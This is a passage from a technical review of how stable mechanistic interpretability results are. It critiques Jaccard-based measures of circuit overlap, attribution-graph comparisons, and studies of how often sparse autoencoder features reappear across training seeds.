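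They then ran EAP-IG on GPT-2 small, Llama 3.2 1B and its instruction-tuned version, using three tasks. The first task was subject-verb agreement. The second was indirect object identification, in which the model must complete a sentence such as "Then, Mary and John went to the store. John gave a drink to" with "Mary". The third was the greater-than task, in which the model must continue "The war lasted from the year 1332 to the year 13" with a number above 32.

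Besides drawing 100 bootstrap samples, they generated new datasets of the same kind and paraphrased the prompts of two tasks. The table gives the mean Jaccard index between circuits:

| Task | Model | Bootstrap | New datasets | Paraphrases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Indirect object | GPT-2 small | 0.67 | 0.88 | 0.89 |
| Indirect object | Llama | 0.39 | 0.86 | 0.88 |
| Indirect object | Llama Instruct | 0.34 | 0.76 | 0.74 |
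| Greater-than | Llama | 0.42 | 0.74 | 0.64 |
| Greater-than | Llama Instruct | 0.33 | 0.51 | 0.85 |
| Subject-verb | GPT-2 small | 1.00 | 1.00 | – |
| Subject-verb | Llama | 0.66 | 0.80 | – |
| Subject-verb | Llama Instruct | 0.69 | 0.77 | – |
| Reported mean | | 0.561 | 0.790 | 0.799 |

The reported means for bootstrapping and paraphrasing cover different sets of tasks. On the five combinations that have results for both, bootstrapping averages 0.43 and paraphrasing 0.80, which is a wider gap than the one between the reported means.

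Méloux and colleagues conclude that circuits are more robust to changes in the prompts than to sampling noise. That would be odd, because two new datasets should differ from each other about as much as two bootstrap samples of the same size. A circuit's error is the share of prompts on which its answer differs from the full model's. For Llama on the indirect-object task, the error was 66% with bootstrap samples, 15% with new datasets and 16% with paraphrases. They take the high bootstrap error as a sign that circuits generalize badly to small changes in the data, but the error rates suggest that resampling didn't cause it. The circuit from the original dataset already had an error of 65%, and in all eight rows of the table, the bootstrap error is within two percentage points of the original one.

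Bootstrapping therefore didn't make the circuits worse. The other two experiments probably used prompts or circuit sizes that gave better circuits to begin with, so the table can't show whether resampling or rewording changes a circuit more.

The comparison between models has a similar problem. On the indirect-object task, Llama's circuits were less stable than GPT-2's, but they also had about seven connections, compared with GPT-2's 20, and disagreed with the full model on most prompts. Llama's mean of 0.39 had a standard deviation of 0.33, so some pairs of circuits must have been nearly identical and others nearly disjoint.

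### Small circuits and the 0.8 bar

Méloux and colleagues also kept the data fixed and varied the settings. For Llama Instruct on the indirect-object task, they compared each circuit with a median circuit of six connections. The two sizes and the Jaccard index together determine how many connections a pair shares:

| Scoring method | Connections | Jaccard | Connections shared | Highest possible Jaccard |
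|---|---|---|---|---|
| EAP | 3 | 0.286 | 2 | 0.50 |
| EAP-IG, steps between inputs | 7 | 0.182 | 2 | 0.86 |
| EAP-IG, steps between internal states | 12 | 0.125 | 2 | 0.50 |
| Gradients at the two prompts only | 9 | 0.071 | 1 | 0.67 |

The first three circuits each share the same number of connections with the median circuit, so their indices differ only because the circuits differ in size. Two of the EAP circuit's three connections are in the median circuit, although its index of 0.286 makes it look unstable, and a perfect match was impossible.

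On the greater-than task, one circuit had an index of 0.086, and Méloux and colleagues describe it as almost disjoint from the median circuit. Three of its ten connections were among the 28 in the median circuit. Another circuit had an index of 0.571, although all 16 of its connections were in the median circuit.

They tentatively suggest calling a circuit stable only if its mean Jaccard index is above 0.8 over at least 100 bootstrap samples. Of their own eight results, only subject-verb agreement in GPT-2 small passes, and that circuit consists of a single connection. Finding the same connection out of 32,491 every time is not due to chance, but it shows only that one connection scored far higher than the rest.

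The Jaccard bar of 0.8 is also stricter than it looks. Two circuits of equal size share 75% of their connections at an index of 0.6 and 89% at 0.8. Correcting for chance hardly lowers these figures because there are so many possible connections. GPT-2's circuits for the indirect-object task had a mean index of 0.67, which converts to a kappa of roughly 0.80. They would count as "excellent" on the kappa scale but fail the Jaccard bar. Neither threshold is based on evidence about what goes wrong below it.

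### One task, many templates

Wu and colleagues compared circuits with the same target number of connections to avoid the problem of size. They tested GPT-2 small, GPT-2 XL and two Pythia models on the same three tasks, separately for each sentence template. Across subsamples of 1,000 prompts, CEAP's circuits had a Jaccard index at least as high as EAP-IG's, and often higher. CEAP's circuits also reproduced the models' behaviour about as well as EAP-IG's, so their stability did not come from ignoring the task. Wu and colleagues plausibly attribute the improvement to the better ranking, but their theorem concerns the order of the scores, not how much the scores vary between samples.

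The nearly disjoint circuits for different subject-verb templates come from another experiment, which found a separate circuit for each of 1,000 prompts. For example, GPT-2's circuit for "The senators like to watch television shows and" has 712 connections, and its circuit for "The teachers the parent" has 754. The two circuits share 164 connections (a Jaccard index of 0.126), while random circuits of these sizes would share about 17.

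This seems to conflict with the mean of 0.799 that Méloux and colleagues found for paraphrases, but the two experiments differ. Méloux and colleagues did not paraphrase the subject-verb prompts. They also averaged scores over a dataset before selecting a circuit, whereas Wu and colleagues compared circuits for single prompts. If every paraphrased dataset contains a similar mix of sentence types, the averages can agree even though each type uses its own connections. Averaging can also hide a connection that raises the output for one template and lowers it for another.

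The subject-verb templates are not really paraphrases either. The verb must agree with the first noun after "The senators like to watch television shows and", but with the second noun after "The teachers the parent". A person might call both subject-verb agreement, but a rule such as "agree with the latest noun" would work only for the second template.

Nearly disjoint circuits are also an extreme case. Wu and colleagues tested small models trained on Python code, using circuits that contained about 5% of all connections. In one ordinary model, circuits for different templates had a mean Jaccard index of 0.37 on one task and 0.39 on another. Two circuits of equal size with a Jaccard index this high share more than half of their connections.

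They also tested models whose training had set most of the weights to zero, hoping that less capacity would force the templates to share a circuit. Overlap between templates rose as the number of nonzero weights fell. But overlap between circuits for different tasks rose by a similar amount, so the models may have reused the same few parts for everything. Without the comparison between tasks, the rise would have looked like evidence for a common circuit.

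Wu and colleagues conclude that finding a complete circuit for a task may be impossible because nobody can test every template. Their results show that a circuit needs testing on new templates, but not that the number of distinct circuits keeps growing, since the subject-verb templates for GPT-2 small fell into only two groups. One could settle the disagreement with the paraphrasing result by averaging the scores within each template, selecting circuits of equal size, and comparing the overlap between templates with the overlap between two halves of the same template.

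### Attribution graphs

An attribution graph describes how a model processes a single prompt. Its nodes are learned features from a large dictionary, so retraining the dictionary would change them. Its connections show how strongly these features affect one another and the output.

Birardi and Paulo (2026), in *Automatically Interpreting Attribution Graphs via Probe Prompting*, made attribution graphs for Gemma 2 2B with prompts such as "The capital of the state containing Dallas is". For each of 97 entities, they wrote five differently worded prompts with the same answer. The mean Jaccard index between feature sets was 0.465 for US cities, 0.364 for products, 0.308 for books and 0.286 for paintings. All four were significantly above chance in a permutation test with 2,000 shuffles (p < 0.001).

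Birardi and Paulo present these figures as overlap across phrasings, but the number of pairs doesn't fit that description. Fifty US cities with five prompts each would give 500 pairs of prompts about the same city. They count 1,225, which is the number of pairs that 50 cities can form. The index therefore seems to compare questions about different cities, such as Dallas and Oakland. The results by layer fit this reading. For US cities, the index fell from 0.54 in the early layers to 0.29 in the late ones, and Birardi and Paulo explain that late layers contain features specific to each entity.

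The significance test adds little. The dictionary has about 2.5 million features, so two random sets of 500 would share 0.1 features on average, and almost any two English questions would share more than that. Birardi and Paulo don't report the average overlap of the shuffled sets, so we can't calculate a corrected score from their test.

The figures are more useful as a baseline. In the worked example, the graphs for Dallas and Oakland share 148 of the 265 features that appear in either graph, including many for prepositions and other parts of the question. The graphs for two wordings of the Dallas question should share more than that before anyone attributes the overlap to Dallas.

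### Different connections, same behaviour

Two circuits can work about equally well even if they share few or no connections. For subject-verb agreement in GPT-2 small, Méloux and colleagues found the same one-connection circuit with most settings of EAP-IG, with an error of about 6%. Another version of EAP-IG returned a circuit of 21 connections, with an error of 5%. The two circuits have no connections in common, so their Jaccard index is zero.

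*Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) reports a similar result for the choice of threshold. Moving the threshold one step in either direction changed the circuit's size by a factor of two to three, so the Jaccard index between the old and new circuits could not have been above 0.5. Yet transfer efficiency, a score for how well the circuits work on other inputs, changed by at most 5.5 percentage points.

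Similar error rates can also mean that the circuits fail in the same way. For Llama Instruct on the indirect-object task, circuits of 3, 6, 7, 9 and 12 connections all had an error of 69%. There is no comparison with an empty circuit, which gives the model's answer to the contrasting prompt. If the empty circuit's error is also 69%, none of these connections contributed measurably, and their stability hardly matters.

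Faithfulness, the usual alternative to the error rate, is the circuit's effect on the output divided by the full model's effect. Wu and colleagues show that this ratio becomes extreme on prompts where the full model's effect is close to zero. On one prompt, the ratio differed from the ideal value of 1 by 0.27 for a circuit with 31 connections and by about 80 for a larger circuit. They recommend adding up the effects over all prompts before dividing. For example, if the model's effects on two prompts are 0.50 and 0.01 and the circuit's are 0.45 and 0.03, the separate ratios are 0.9 and 3, but the combined ratio is 0.48/0.51, or about 0.94. However, adding up the effects lets errors in opposite directions cancel out.

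Benchmark scores based on faithfulness can be misleading too. *Matryoshka Attribution* (Arora, Acharya and colleagues, 2026) presents a method that learns attribution scores by training. Each training step draws a random circuit size k, patches everything outside the current top k, and adjusts the attribution scores to preserve the model's original answer. The method averaged 5.6 on a public benchmark, against 1.95 for the runner-up. The benchmark averages faithfulness over many circuit sizes, so circuits that matched the model exactly would score about 1, and a random ranking gets about 0.25. A score of 5.6 means the circuits exaggerate the model's preference several times over.

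A method that involves random training could return different circuits with different seeds. Low variance in benchmark scores between seeds would show that the circuits perform similarly, but they could still contain different parts.

Running each circuit on the other's prompt tests function more directly. Wu and colleagues did this for the prompts about the senators and the teachers, measuring how much more probability the model gave to correct verb forms than to wrong ones. On the senators prompt, the full model scored 0.35 and the circuit from the teachers prompt scored 0.26, so most of the effect survived. On the teachers prompt, the full model scored 0.12 and the circuit from the senators prompt scored −0.22, so it favoured the wrong form. The Jaccard index is the same in both directions, so it could not have revealed this difference.

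### Selection frequencies for connections

Méloux and colleagues report selection frequencies for 330 greater-than circuits in GPT-2 small. Of the 32,491 connections, 464 appeared in at least one circuit, 231 in at least 10% of the circuits, and only a handful in more than 80%. But these circuits came from many combinations of settings, so a low frequency may only mean that one scoring method selects different connections from the others.

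*CIRCUS* (Parekh, 2026) adapts stability selection to attribution graphs. The method prunes one graph with several combinations of thresholds for nodes and connections, then keeps the connections that survive every time. If the combinations simply run from lenient to strict, the result is always the strictest circuit, as happened on all 50 test prompts for Gemma 2 2B. With nine combinations that were strict on nodes and lenient on connections or the reverse, this happened on only eight prompts. The mean Jaccard index between these nine versions of the graph was 0.33, but this is weak evidence about the model because Parekh chose the combinations to differ.

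Patching the nodes of the surviving circuit moved the output almost three times as far towards another prompt's answer as patching the same number of random nodes. The surviving connections therefore matter for the prompt. But all the versions come from one graph of one prompt, so their frequencies can't show what would happen with new data. Parekh also notes that stability selection's error bound doesn't apply.

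In *BlackboxNLP-2025 MIB Shared Task*, Nikankin, Arad and colleagues (2025) compute each connection's score on many bootstrap samples of the data and keep the connection if a confidence interval for its mean score does not include a threshold. To get the interval, they divide the standard deviation of the bootstrap scores by the square root of the number of bootstrap samples. This makes the interval too narrow, because that standard deviation is already the standard error of the original score. With 100 bootstrap samples the interval is ten times too narrow, and with enough of them nearly every connection would pass a threshold of zero.

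Nobody seems to have combined the two ideas by recording how often each connection enters the circuit on random half-samples of prompts. With gradient methods, this would take little compute. The score for a dataset is an average of scores for single prompts, so researchers could store the single-prompt scores and average them again for each half-sample without rerunning the model. In GPT-2 small, with a threshold of 90%, the error bound would be about 0.02 connections for circuits of 20 connections and 26 for circuits of 826, the target size in the senators example.

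Calculating frequencies separately for each template would help explain an intermediate overall frequency. If a connection's frequency is near 50% within every template, its score is probably close to the cutoff. If its frequency is near 100% for some templates and near zero for others, more prompts of the same kind would not settle whether it belongs to the task.

*Query Circuits* (2025) builds one circuit from the original prompt and one from each of several paraphrases, then keeps the most faithful. This can find a better circuit, but a new set of paraphrases might lead to a different choice, so the chosen circuit's stability still needs to be tested.

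### A measure for circuits

If the analyst sets the circuit size k, the formula for highlighted words, (o − b) / (k − b), also works for circuits, but the baseline b has to change. Here o is the average overlap between circuits found on separate halves of the prompts, and b is the average overlap with circuits of the same size for other tasks in the same model. If circuits of 200 connections share 150 between halves and 60 with other tasks, the score is 90/140, or 0.64. Kuncheva's index would be 0.75, because it also counts connections that the model uses for almost everything. For a claim about a whole task, the two halves should contain different templates.

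For attribution graphs, o is the overlap between two wordings of the same question, and the baseline b is the overlap between questions about different entities. The baseline can be high: for US cities, the Jaccard index is 0.465, which means that different cities share about 63% of their features if the sets are of equal size. Two wordings of one question that shared 70% of their features would then score only about 0.2.

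Cohen's kappa is safer than the Jaccard index for comparing circuits when the method chooses the circuit size, and readers also need to know both sizes. For large circuits, the comparison should also weight connections by importance. In one of Parekh's analyses, a core of 625 connections carried 78% of the total weight in the graph, and adding another 35,725 raised this only to 96%. Two circuits that shared this core but each added 5,000 different connections would have a Jaccard index of 0.06, even though the shared core carries most of the weight.

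The circuit found on each half of the prompts should also be tested on the other half, with an empty circuit for comparison. If the two circuits share few connections but both work well on the other half, the model has several circuits that can perform the task, and it would be wrong to present any one of them as "the" circuit. If they fail on the other half, either the model uses different mechanisms for the two halves or the scores were too noisy to find a circuit. Repeating the test on two halves of the prompts from a single template would help distinguish these two explanations.

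## Experiments on sparse autoencoders

Researchers can compare circuits from one model by counting shared connections. But two separately trained SAEs have no common list of features, so researchers first have to match the features of one dictionary with those of the other, and the measured overlap depends on the matching method.

### Which features count as the same?

An SAE feature has two directions in the space of the model's internal states. The encoder direction determines which states activate the feature, and the decoder direction is what the feature adds to the reconstruction when active. Most studies compare decoder directions by their cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones. The usual threshold for a match is 0.7, an angle of about 46 degrees.

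One-to-one matching gives every feature exactly one partner, using the Hungarian algorithm to maximize the total similarity of the pairs. Many-to-one matching pairs each feature with the most similar one in the other dictionary, so several features can share a partner. The choice makes little difference in practice. When Gerasimov and colleagues tried both, the two sets of matched features had a Jaccard index of 0.978.

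A cosine of 0.7 is very unlikely to arise by chance, because random directions in a space with hundreds of dimensions are nearly perpendicular. In the 768 dimensions of GPT-2 small, two random directions have an average absolute cosine of about 0.03. For the best match among 16,384 random features, an upper estimate of the average cosine is √(2 ln 16,384 / 768) ≈ 0.16.

Real features cluster in some regions, which might make accidental matches more likely. Lim, Dasari and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders* by rotating one whole dictionary at random. The rotation keeps the angles between the dictionary's own features but destroys any correspondence with the other dictionary. No match reached 0.7. However, the rotation also removes any similarity that arises because the model's internal states vary much more in some directions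 than in others. The test therefore doesn't show how many matches this uneven variation alone would produce.

A match at 0.7 is far from chance, but it is also far from identity. Two features that both have a cosine of 0.7 with a third can be perpendicular to each other. Li (2026), in *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds*, gives a formula that shows what such a match is worth. It compares what a feature and its match add to the internal states:

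relative difference = 1 + r² − 2rcρ.

Here c is the cosine of the decoder directions, ρ measures how closely the two features' activations agree from token to token, and r is the ratio of their overall strengths. Even if the activations agree perfectly and r has its best possible value, the difference is still 1 − c². At c = 0.7 this is 0.51, so about half of the first feature's contribution is missing. Li accepts a difference of at most 0.25, which requires a cosine of at least 0.87.

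In the main test, Li removed a feature from an image model, separately removed its match from another SAE, and compared how the model's output changed. The two changes were nearly the same for 12 to 70% of matched pairs, depending on the model and layer, and for none of the pairs after Li shuffled the matches. The matched pairs included both weak and strong matches. Results may differ for language models.

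### Why one study found 30% and another 75%

Paulo and Belrose used a strict rule, counting a feature as shared only if its encoder and decoder directions both matched it to the same partner with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7. They found that 30% of features were shared for Llama 3 8B, and 42% for two SAEs with 32,768 features on the much smaller Pythia-160M.

They then trained seven more SAEs on Pythia. On average, about 35% of the features in one SAE had no match in any of the other eight. If every feature had the same 42% chance of a match in each of the other SAEs, independently of the rest, only 0.58⁸, or about 1%, would have had no match. Some features must therefore reappear much more reliably than others, which a single percentage for the whole dictionary can't show.

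Gerasimov and colleagues measured these differences by training 96 SAEs on GPT-2, each with 16,384 features. A feature's reappearance rate is the share of the other 95 SAEs that contain a match, meaning a feature whose decoder vector has a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 with its own. The mean rate was about 75%. They called a feature stable if its rate was at least 95% (a match in 91 or more SAEs) and unstable if its rate was at most 5%. They found that 52% of the features were stable and 10% were unstable.

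The matching rule is a more likely cause of the gap between 0.75 and 30% than the larger number of SAEs, because Gerasimov and colleagues compared only decoder directions. Adding SAEs does not in itself raise the mean reappearance rate, which equals the average share of features that have a match in one other SAE, just as selection frequencies add up to the average overlap between runs.

Jedryszek and Crook (2026), in *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization*, trained SAEs on images of handwritten digits and applied both rules to them. In one setting, 48% of features had a match by decoder direction alone, but only 1.7% met the strict rule. That gap is probably unusually large, but it shows how much the encoder requirement can matter.

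Dictionary size is another likely cause. Paulo and Belrose found that larger dictionaries share a smaller proportion of their features, and the Llama dictionary was eight times as large as the GPT-2 dictionary. The two studies also used different language models and different parts of the network, so we can't tell how much each difference contributed.

### What unstable features do

In the GPT-2 experiment, unstable features were active on 0.18% of tokens on average, and stable ones on 0.44%. Gerasimov and colleagues allowed for this difference by removing four times as many unstable features as stable ones. Removing the unstable features still did much less damage to the reconstruction, and less damage to GPT-2's next-token predictions when the reconstruction replaced the original state.

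Automatically generated descriptions also differed between stable and unstable features. The word "substring" appeared in 39% of descriptions of unstable features and 11% of descriptions of stable ones, while "phrase" appeared in 4% and 32% respectively. Many unstable features seem to respond to fragments of words, capital letters or punctuation.

These results suggest that unstable features matter little on average. However, a feature that is active on one token in 10,000 could determine the model's answer there and still have almost no effect on an average over all tokens.

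Unstable features are also less arbitrary than their low reappearance rates suggest. Suppose one SAE has four perpendicular features, and another has four features that each mix the first four in equal amounts, with different signs. Every cosine between the two sets can be 0.5 or −0.5, so no feature has a match at the 0.7 threshold, yet both sets span the same four-dimensional space.

Gerasimov and colleagues found signs of this in GPT-2. The main directions spanned by one SAE's unstable features captured another SAE's unstable features almost as well as they captured the first SAE's own. The researchers also trained a simple classifier to recognize one SAE's unstable features from their decoder directions, and it worked nearly as well on another SAE. Its F1 score, which combines the share of unstable features it finds with the share of features it labels unstable that really are, was around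 0.7. Labelling every feature as unstable would have scored about 0.2.

Chance agreement is a much bigger problem for subspaces than for single directions. A random subspace with r of the d dimensions contains, on average, r/d of a vector's squared length. By one measure of effective dimension, GPT-2's unstable features occupied 59 to 65% of the available dimensions, compared with about 80% for the stable ones. A random subspace as large as the one for unstable features would contain about 60% of any feature's squared length on average. The classifier's ability to recognize unstable features in another SAE is better evidence than subspace overlap that these features have a region of their own, because chance would not explain it.

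A simulation showed that an ambiguous choice of axes alone can cause instability. Of 100 true features, 80 pointed in independent directions and 20 lay in a single plane. SAEs found the 80 almost every time, while the features in the plane had a reappearance rate of about 0.25. Gerasimov and colleagues don't claim that all instability in real models arises this way.

They also trained SAEs on a GPT-2 with random weights, which had learned nothing about language. Hardly any features were stable, although automatic descriptions of them could still score well. A convincing description therefore doesn't show that a feature will reappear, which has to be checked separately.

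### Sparsity and the type of SAE

SAEs differ in how they limit the number of active features. A ReLU SAE has a penalty on total activation, a TopK SAE keeps the k most active features for each token, and a JumpReLU SAE learns a separate activation threshold for each feature. For GPT-2, Gerasimov and colleagues report:

| SAE type | Active features per token | Variance explained | Stable | Unstable |
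|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 62 | 0.83 | 81% | 0.3% |
| TopK | 32 | 0.86 | 62% | 5% |
| TopK | 64 | 0.89 | 52% | 10% |
| TopK | 80 | 0.90 | 50% | 12% |
| JumpReLU | 93 | 0.90 | 60% | 4% |

The ReLU SAE was by far the most stable but had the worst reconstruction. Among TopK SAEs, allowing more active features improved reconstruction but lowered stability. The JumpReLU SAE explained as much variance as the largest TopK SAE with a third as many unstable features, so better reconstruction doesn't always reduce stability.

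Lim and colleagues found a much steeper fall on Pythia-70M. They trained three SAEs for each value of k and counted a feature as stable if it had a match in both of the others. The share of stable features was 64% with 64 active features per token, 56% with 128, and only 3% with 256. In the last case, 69% of the dictionary never activated, but even among the features that did, only about 16% were stable. One probable reason is that the model's internal states have just 512 dimensions, so with 256 features available for every token, many different dictionaries can reconstruct the states well.

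Sparsity can't be the whole explanation. Jedryszek and Crook trained TopK SAEs on the same layer of the same model, with 40 to 320 active features. At every setting, fewer than 10% of their features had a match by decoder direction. Their dictionaries were twice as large, which probably lowered the share, but a gap this wide suggests that details of training also matter.

### More data

In *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026) asked how much data an SAE needs. They trained SAEs on 5, 25 and 50 million tokens and compared each with a reference SAE trained on 500 million. For one type of SAE on Gemma 2 2B, the share of features that met the strict rule was 2% at 5 million tokens, 17% at 25 million and 29% at 50 million.

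The quality of the reconstruction hardly changed with more data. The model kept most of its ability to predict the next token when the reconstruction replaced the original state. For SAEs with 80 active features per token, it kept 97.9% with 5 million tokens of data and 98.7% with 500 million. Reconstruction alone therefore gave almost no reason to use more data.

The 29% has no clear ceiling to compare it with. If two SAEs trained on 500 million tokens with different seeds shared only 35% of their features, then 50 million tokens would be almost enough. The SAEs also probably started from the same random values, because in two of the three example pairs in the paper, the matched features have the same position in both dictionaries, such as number 2,782. Each dictionary has thousands of positions, so this would almost never happen with independent SAEs. SAEs with different seeds would probably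 share fewer features.

Shared starting values have also complicated other work. Paulo and Belrose learned that every SAE in Gemma Scope, a public collection from Google DeepMind, started from the same seed. They think the shared seed helped another group match features between neighbouring layers.

It is also unclear how much of the improvement came from the data. Ghosh and colleagues write that each token was used once and that all the SAEs took the same number of training steps. These can't both be true if the batch size was fixed, so the SAEs with less data may also have had less training.

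The threshold can even change which type of SAE looks more reproducible. On Qwen3 8B, with 50 million tokens, Ghosh and colleagues found these shares of matched features:

| SAE type | Threshold 0.3 | Threshold 0.5 | Threshold 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 62% | 41% | 30% |
| BatchTopK | 73% | 49% | 18% |

BatchTopK, a variant of TopK that sets the number of active features for a whole batch of tokens, scores higher at thresholds of 0.3 and 0.5 but lower at 0.7. With BatchTopK, more features have rough counterparts but fewer have close ones, which a result at a single threshold would not show.

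More data can't fix every kind of instability. Ghosh and colleagues prove that SAEs trained on smaller and larger samples converge to the same dictionary under several conditions, including that there is only one best dictionary, apart from feature order. The gene lists had a similar limit, since more patients reduce noise but can't help distinguish between equally informative genes. In the GPT-2 experiment, the share of unstable features fell early in training, then levelled off at about 8% after 10 billion tokens.

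### Predicting stability from one SAE

Training dozens of SAEs takes a lot of compute, so Lim and colleagues tried to predict which features would be stable from a single one. They used six properties of each feature, including how often it activates, how strongly, and how much the reconstruction worsens without it. They judged the predictions by the probability that a random stable feature gets a higher score than a random unstable one, which is 0.5 for guessing. For SAEs with 64 active features, the six properties together reached 0.87. They left out features with a match in only one of the other two SAEs, which made the task easier.

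The best single predictor, scoring 0.82, was crowding, the average cosine between a feature and its ten nearest neighbours in the same dictionary. Lim and colleagues had expected the opposite, because they thought a crowded region would leave more freedom to choose different directions. Crowded features might also appear more stable than they are, since they could match a neighbour of their true counterpart.

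Two checks provide evidence against this. After the random rotation, crowding no longer predicted which features had the closest matches. When Lim and colleagues compared activations across tokens, a feature and its match had a median correlation of 0.90, while the correlation with the second-best match was close to zero. Agreement was highest in the most crowded regions.

Activation frequency was a poor predictor, with a score of 0.61. Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2025) had found in *Position* a clear relation between frequency and consistency. In their SAEs, the average cosine between matched features rose from 0.51 for the rarest group to 0.96 for the most frequent. But these two groups contained only 160 of more than 16,000 features. Most features had intermediate frequencies, where the averages differed much less. Frequency therefore can't separate stable from unstable features well.

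A predictor fitted on Pythia-70M worked almost as well on two larger Pythia models as predictors fitted directly on those models. On GPT-2, it scored 0.41, worse than guessing, until Lim and colleagues rescaled the six properties to GPT-2's range, which raised the score to 0.77. The predictor could help researchers choose which features to study first, but checking it on a new type of model still requires at least one set of repeated runs.

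### Should training aim for consistency?

Song and colleagues argue that researchers should treat consistency between runs as a main goal when designing and evaluating SAEs. If every new SAE has different features, researchers have to relabel them all and cannot easily replicate a finding about a particular feature. Researchers who steer a model by strengthening or removing a feature also assume that the feature is more than an accident of one training run.

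They measure consistency as the average cosine similarity between features after one-to-one matching. The average reached 0.80 for TopK SAEs on Pythia-160M, which they take as evidence that high consistency is achievable. They also had a language model rate the similarity of matched features' descriptions from 1 to 10. Pairs with a cosine above 0.58 scored 8.3 on average, and pairs below 0.11 scored 1.7, so the cosine does reflect similarity in meaning.

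An average cosine of 0.80 is not comparable with a share of matched features. The average would be 0.80 if 80% of the pairs were identical and the rest perpendicular, but also if every pair had a cosine of 0.80. In the second case, all the pairs would pass the usual threshold and none would pass Li's.

Song and colleagues found TopK and BatchTopK SAEs the most consistent, whereas Paulo and Belrose, Gerasimov and colleagues, and Ghosh and colleagues (at the 0.7 threshold) all found ReLU SAEs more stable. Song and colleagues tuned each type for maximum consistency, and their ReLU SAE had many rarely active features, which lower the average consistency over the whole dictionary. Which type is more stable may therefore depend on the tuning and on whether rarely active features are counted.

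The main objection is that several dictionaries may be equally valid, and one of Song and colleagues' own simulations supports it. They trained SAEs with 160 features on data that had only 80 true ones. The learned dictionaries matched the true features with an average cosine of 0.95, but matched one another at only 0.77. With more features than it needed, each SAE had learned different but similarly good versions of the true ones.

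*PhysSAE* (2026) interprets an average cosine of about 0.35 between seeds, for SAEs trained on networks that solve physics equations, as a sign of different but equally valid decompositions. A low cosine can't by itself show that the decompositions are equally valid, because two bad dictionaries would also differ. Equally good reconstruction can't show it either, because a network may use particular directions that only one of the dictionaries contains.

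Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello (2026), in *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders*, reason that if the model has one true mechanism and two SAEs suggest different ones, they can't both be right. That follows only if the features are meant to be the parts the model uses, and not just coordinates for describing its internal states. Measuring consistency can't settle which they are. Removing features and observing the model's behaviour is more informative, because there is no reason to expect arbitrary coordinates to separate one function from another.

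Consistency is also easy to improve in ways that make an SAE less useful. Jedryszek and Crook added a penalty on large weights to TopK SAEs for Pythia-70M. The share of live features that met the strict rule rose from under 2% to about 35%. But in the SAEs with 40 active features per token, the number of live features fell from 16,384 to 1,699. The number of shared features therefore rose much less than the percentage did, from at most about 330 to roughly 600.

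The penalty also appeared to double the success rate of steering the model's output with features, from 6% to 13% of attempts. However, this comparison includes only features with a usable description, and 115 of the 300 features sampled from the penalized SAE had none. If all attempts with those features count as failures, the penalized SAE's success rate is 8%.

Other methods seek consistency without shrinking the dictionary so drastically. *Beyond SAEs* (2026) changes both the training objective and how each input is encoded. Gerasimov and colleagues pooled features from several SAEs, removed near-duplicates, and initialized a new SAE with the features that reappeared most often. After brief training, it explained nearly as much variance as an ordinary SAE. This result is encouraging, but the method requires training several SAEs first.

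### How many other SAEs must have a match?

Lim and colleagues counted a feature as stable if it had a match in both of two other SAEs, while Gerasimov and colleagues required a match in at least 91 of 95. Their shares of stable features can't be compared directly, because requiring a match in every SAE becomes stricter as the number of SAEs grows.

If a feature counts as stable only when it has a match in every other SAE, the share of stable features falls as more SAEs are compared, even when the features are equally reproducible. Suppose every feature has a 90% chance of a match in each other SAE, independently of its matches in the rest. Then 90% of the features count as stable with one other SAE, 81% (0.9²) with two, 66% (0.9⁴) with four, and practically none with 95.

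For the same reason, Lim's 64% is consistent with very different patterns of reappearance. If every feature had a reappearance rate of 0.8, then 0.8², or 64%, of them would have a match in both of the other SAEs. The result would be the same if 64% of the features always reappeared and the rest never did. With four other SAEs, the first case would give 41% and the second would still give 64%. Lim and colleagues trained a set of five SAEs, but used it to test their predictor.

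A cutoff such as 95% helps only if there are enough SAEs. With fewer than 20 others to compare against, a single miss puts a feature below 95%, so the rule again requires a match in every SAE. A feature with a true match rate of 0.9 has a 66% chance of counting as stable when compared against four other SAEs, and about a 3% chance when compared against 95.

The mean reappearance rate doesn't have this problem. Using more SAEs makes it more precise but doesn't systematically raise or lower it. Estimating the rate of a single feature still takes many SAEs. If the true rate is 0.75, the standard error is 0.31 with two other SAEs and 0.04 with 95.

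### Retraining a dictionary and selecting from it

Training a sparse autoencoder (SAE) selects a dictionary of features, and the SAE then selects which of them are active on each token. Nelson and colleagues measured the stability of both selections for TopK SAEs on Pythia-160M with 4,096 features, 40 of them active per token. After one-to-one matching, features from different dictionaries had an average cosine similarity of 0.81. But when two SAEs processed the same token, their active features had a Jaccard index of only 0.40. That corresponds to about 23 shared features out of 40, whereas random selections would share 0.4 on average.

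Some of the disagreement comes from imperfect matches between the dictionaries, but it could persist even if the dictionaries were identical. Suppose a dictionary contains features that point north, east and northeast. An SAE can exactly reconstruct a state to the northeast with the northeast feature alone or with the north and east features together. Nelson and colleagues prove that, for some dictionaries, two encoders can reconstruct the data equally well but activate different features.

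Another version allows negative activations, so a dictionary doesn't need separate features for opposite directions. The average cosine rose only from 0.81 to 0.87, but the overlap of active features rose to about 31 out of 40, so comparing only the dictionaries would have missed most of the improvement.

Explanations of several prompts that use one fixed dictionary share a list of features, so the measures for circuits and attribution graphs apply without matching features first. A claim that also depends on the dictionary needs a separate test with the same prompts and a retrained SAE. Changing the prompts and the dictionary together would give a low overlap without showing which change caused it.

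### A measure for learned features

The reappearance rate is the natural measure for claims about a single feature. It is a selection frequency whose candidates are the features of one chosen SAE. Each column of the selection matrix is one of these features, and each row records which of them have a match in another SAE.

The chosen SAE contains a biased sample of the features that SAEs can find, because reliable features are more likely to be in it. Suppose 100 features appear in every SAE and 1,000 others each appear in 10% of them. An average SAE then has 200 features, half of which always reappear, and its mean reappearance rate is 0.55. But only 9% of all the features that SAEs can find are reliable. The mean rate covers only the features in the chosen SAE, so it doesn't measure what share of all findable features that SAE contains.

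The SAEs should have different starting values and, if possible, different training data. Paulo and Belrose, Gerasimov and colleagues, and Lim and colleagues all used the same data in the same order for every seed. Lim and colleagues acknowledge that this probably makes features easier to match. Stability selection's error bound also doesn't apply to these runs, or to any others that differ only in their seed.

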